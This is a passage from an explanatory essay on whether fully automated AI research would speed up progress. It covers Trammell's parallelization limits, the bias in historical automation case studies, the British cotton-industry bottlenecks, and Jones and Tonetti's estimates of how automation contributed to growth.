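Even fully automated research might not speed up in proportion to the number of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if AI of that quality cost no more to run than today's systems. Estimating how many of them could do useful work at the same time is much harder.

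The economist Phil Trammell studies this problem in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A second factory with the same machines can double the output of robots, but a second research team adds nothing if it discovers the same algorithm as the first. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

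Some steps also have to happen in order. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, each lasting a week, and each round depends on the results of the last. A million researchers might choose better experiments, but the project would still take ten weeks unless they found a way to shorten the rounds or need fewer of them.

Most models of automated research assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell instead adds a limit on how much research effort people or AI systems can use at once. Better tools raise this limit, for example by helping agents share results and avoid repeating one another's work. There are three possible outcomes:

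- If the limit rises at least as fast as the amount of research effort, an explosion happens as in the usual models.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation may make progress faster, but progress does not keep accelerating.

Nobody knows which of these applies to AI. Trammell thinks an explosion is still probable, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem to see when extra agents stop helping. AI systems can share code and notes without years of training, but copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

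Lambert similarly argues that a researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but that few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. This limit would matter less if AI also chose the tasks, although Lambert expects the models to have the same problem.

Combinatorial chemistry let chemists try a huge number of molecules at once, but they still had to improve the best ones in successive rounds. A million AI researchers testing separate ideas would be like a large chemical library. If progress depends mainly on long chains of experiments, adding researchers will help much less than making each experiment faster.

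### Selection bias and the cases where automation paid

The best-known historical cases are a biased sample, because people pick them to explain why automation disappointed. If engineers had automated 100 stages of research and 70 of them had sped up discovery as much as expected, a writer could still take every example from the other 30. The cases show that large gains in one stage can have little effect on the overall pace of discovery, but not how often this happens. To estimate that, someone would have to choose the stages before looking at the results.

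The historical cases are also less independent than they look. Screening, sequencing and AI drug design were all supposed to produce new medicines. Slow trials and the difficulty of predicting what will help patients slowed all three, so as evidence about new drugs they count as little more than one case.

Automating one stage helped when the next stage was short or could also be automated. In prenatal screening, a computer only had to count DNA fragments after sequencing. Similarly, a computer can check many of the proofs that AI finds. The COVID-19 genome led quickly to vaccines partly because governments made the later stages unusually fast.

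Cotton production in Britain shows how a bottleneck can move several times while output keeps growing. In the eighteenth century, the flying shuttle let weavers work faster, and yarn became scarce. Inventors then built spinning machines, which produced so much yarn that weaving became the limit. Power looms removed that limit in the nineteenth century. The comparison with research is imperfect, because in manufacturing a second piece of cloth is as useful as the first. But each shortage gave inventors a strong reason to automate the next stage.

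Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate that automation accounts for around half of past economic growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). The gain comes mostly from giving tasks to machines that keep improving. In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the productivity of machines and other capital at a given task grows at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. At three points a year, a machine that starts out as productive as a worker would be about 2.4 times as productive as the worker after 30 years.

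A stage that looks unimportant when a company automates it can therefore become more valuable later. But most of these gains took decades, partly because people had to invent a new machine for each task. AI companies may be able to use the same system for many tasks, and each improved version can help automate the next task. Anyone who expects AI research to follow the slow historical pattern has to explain which tasks will stay hard to automate long enough to hold back the rest.
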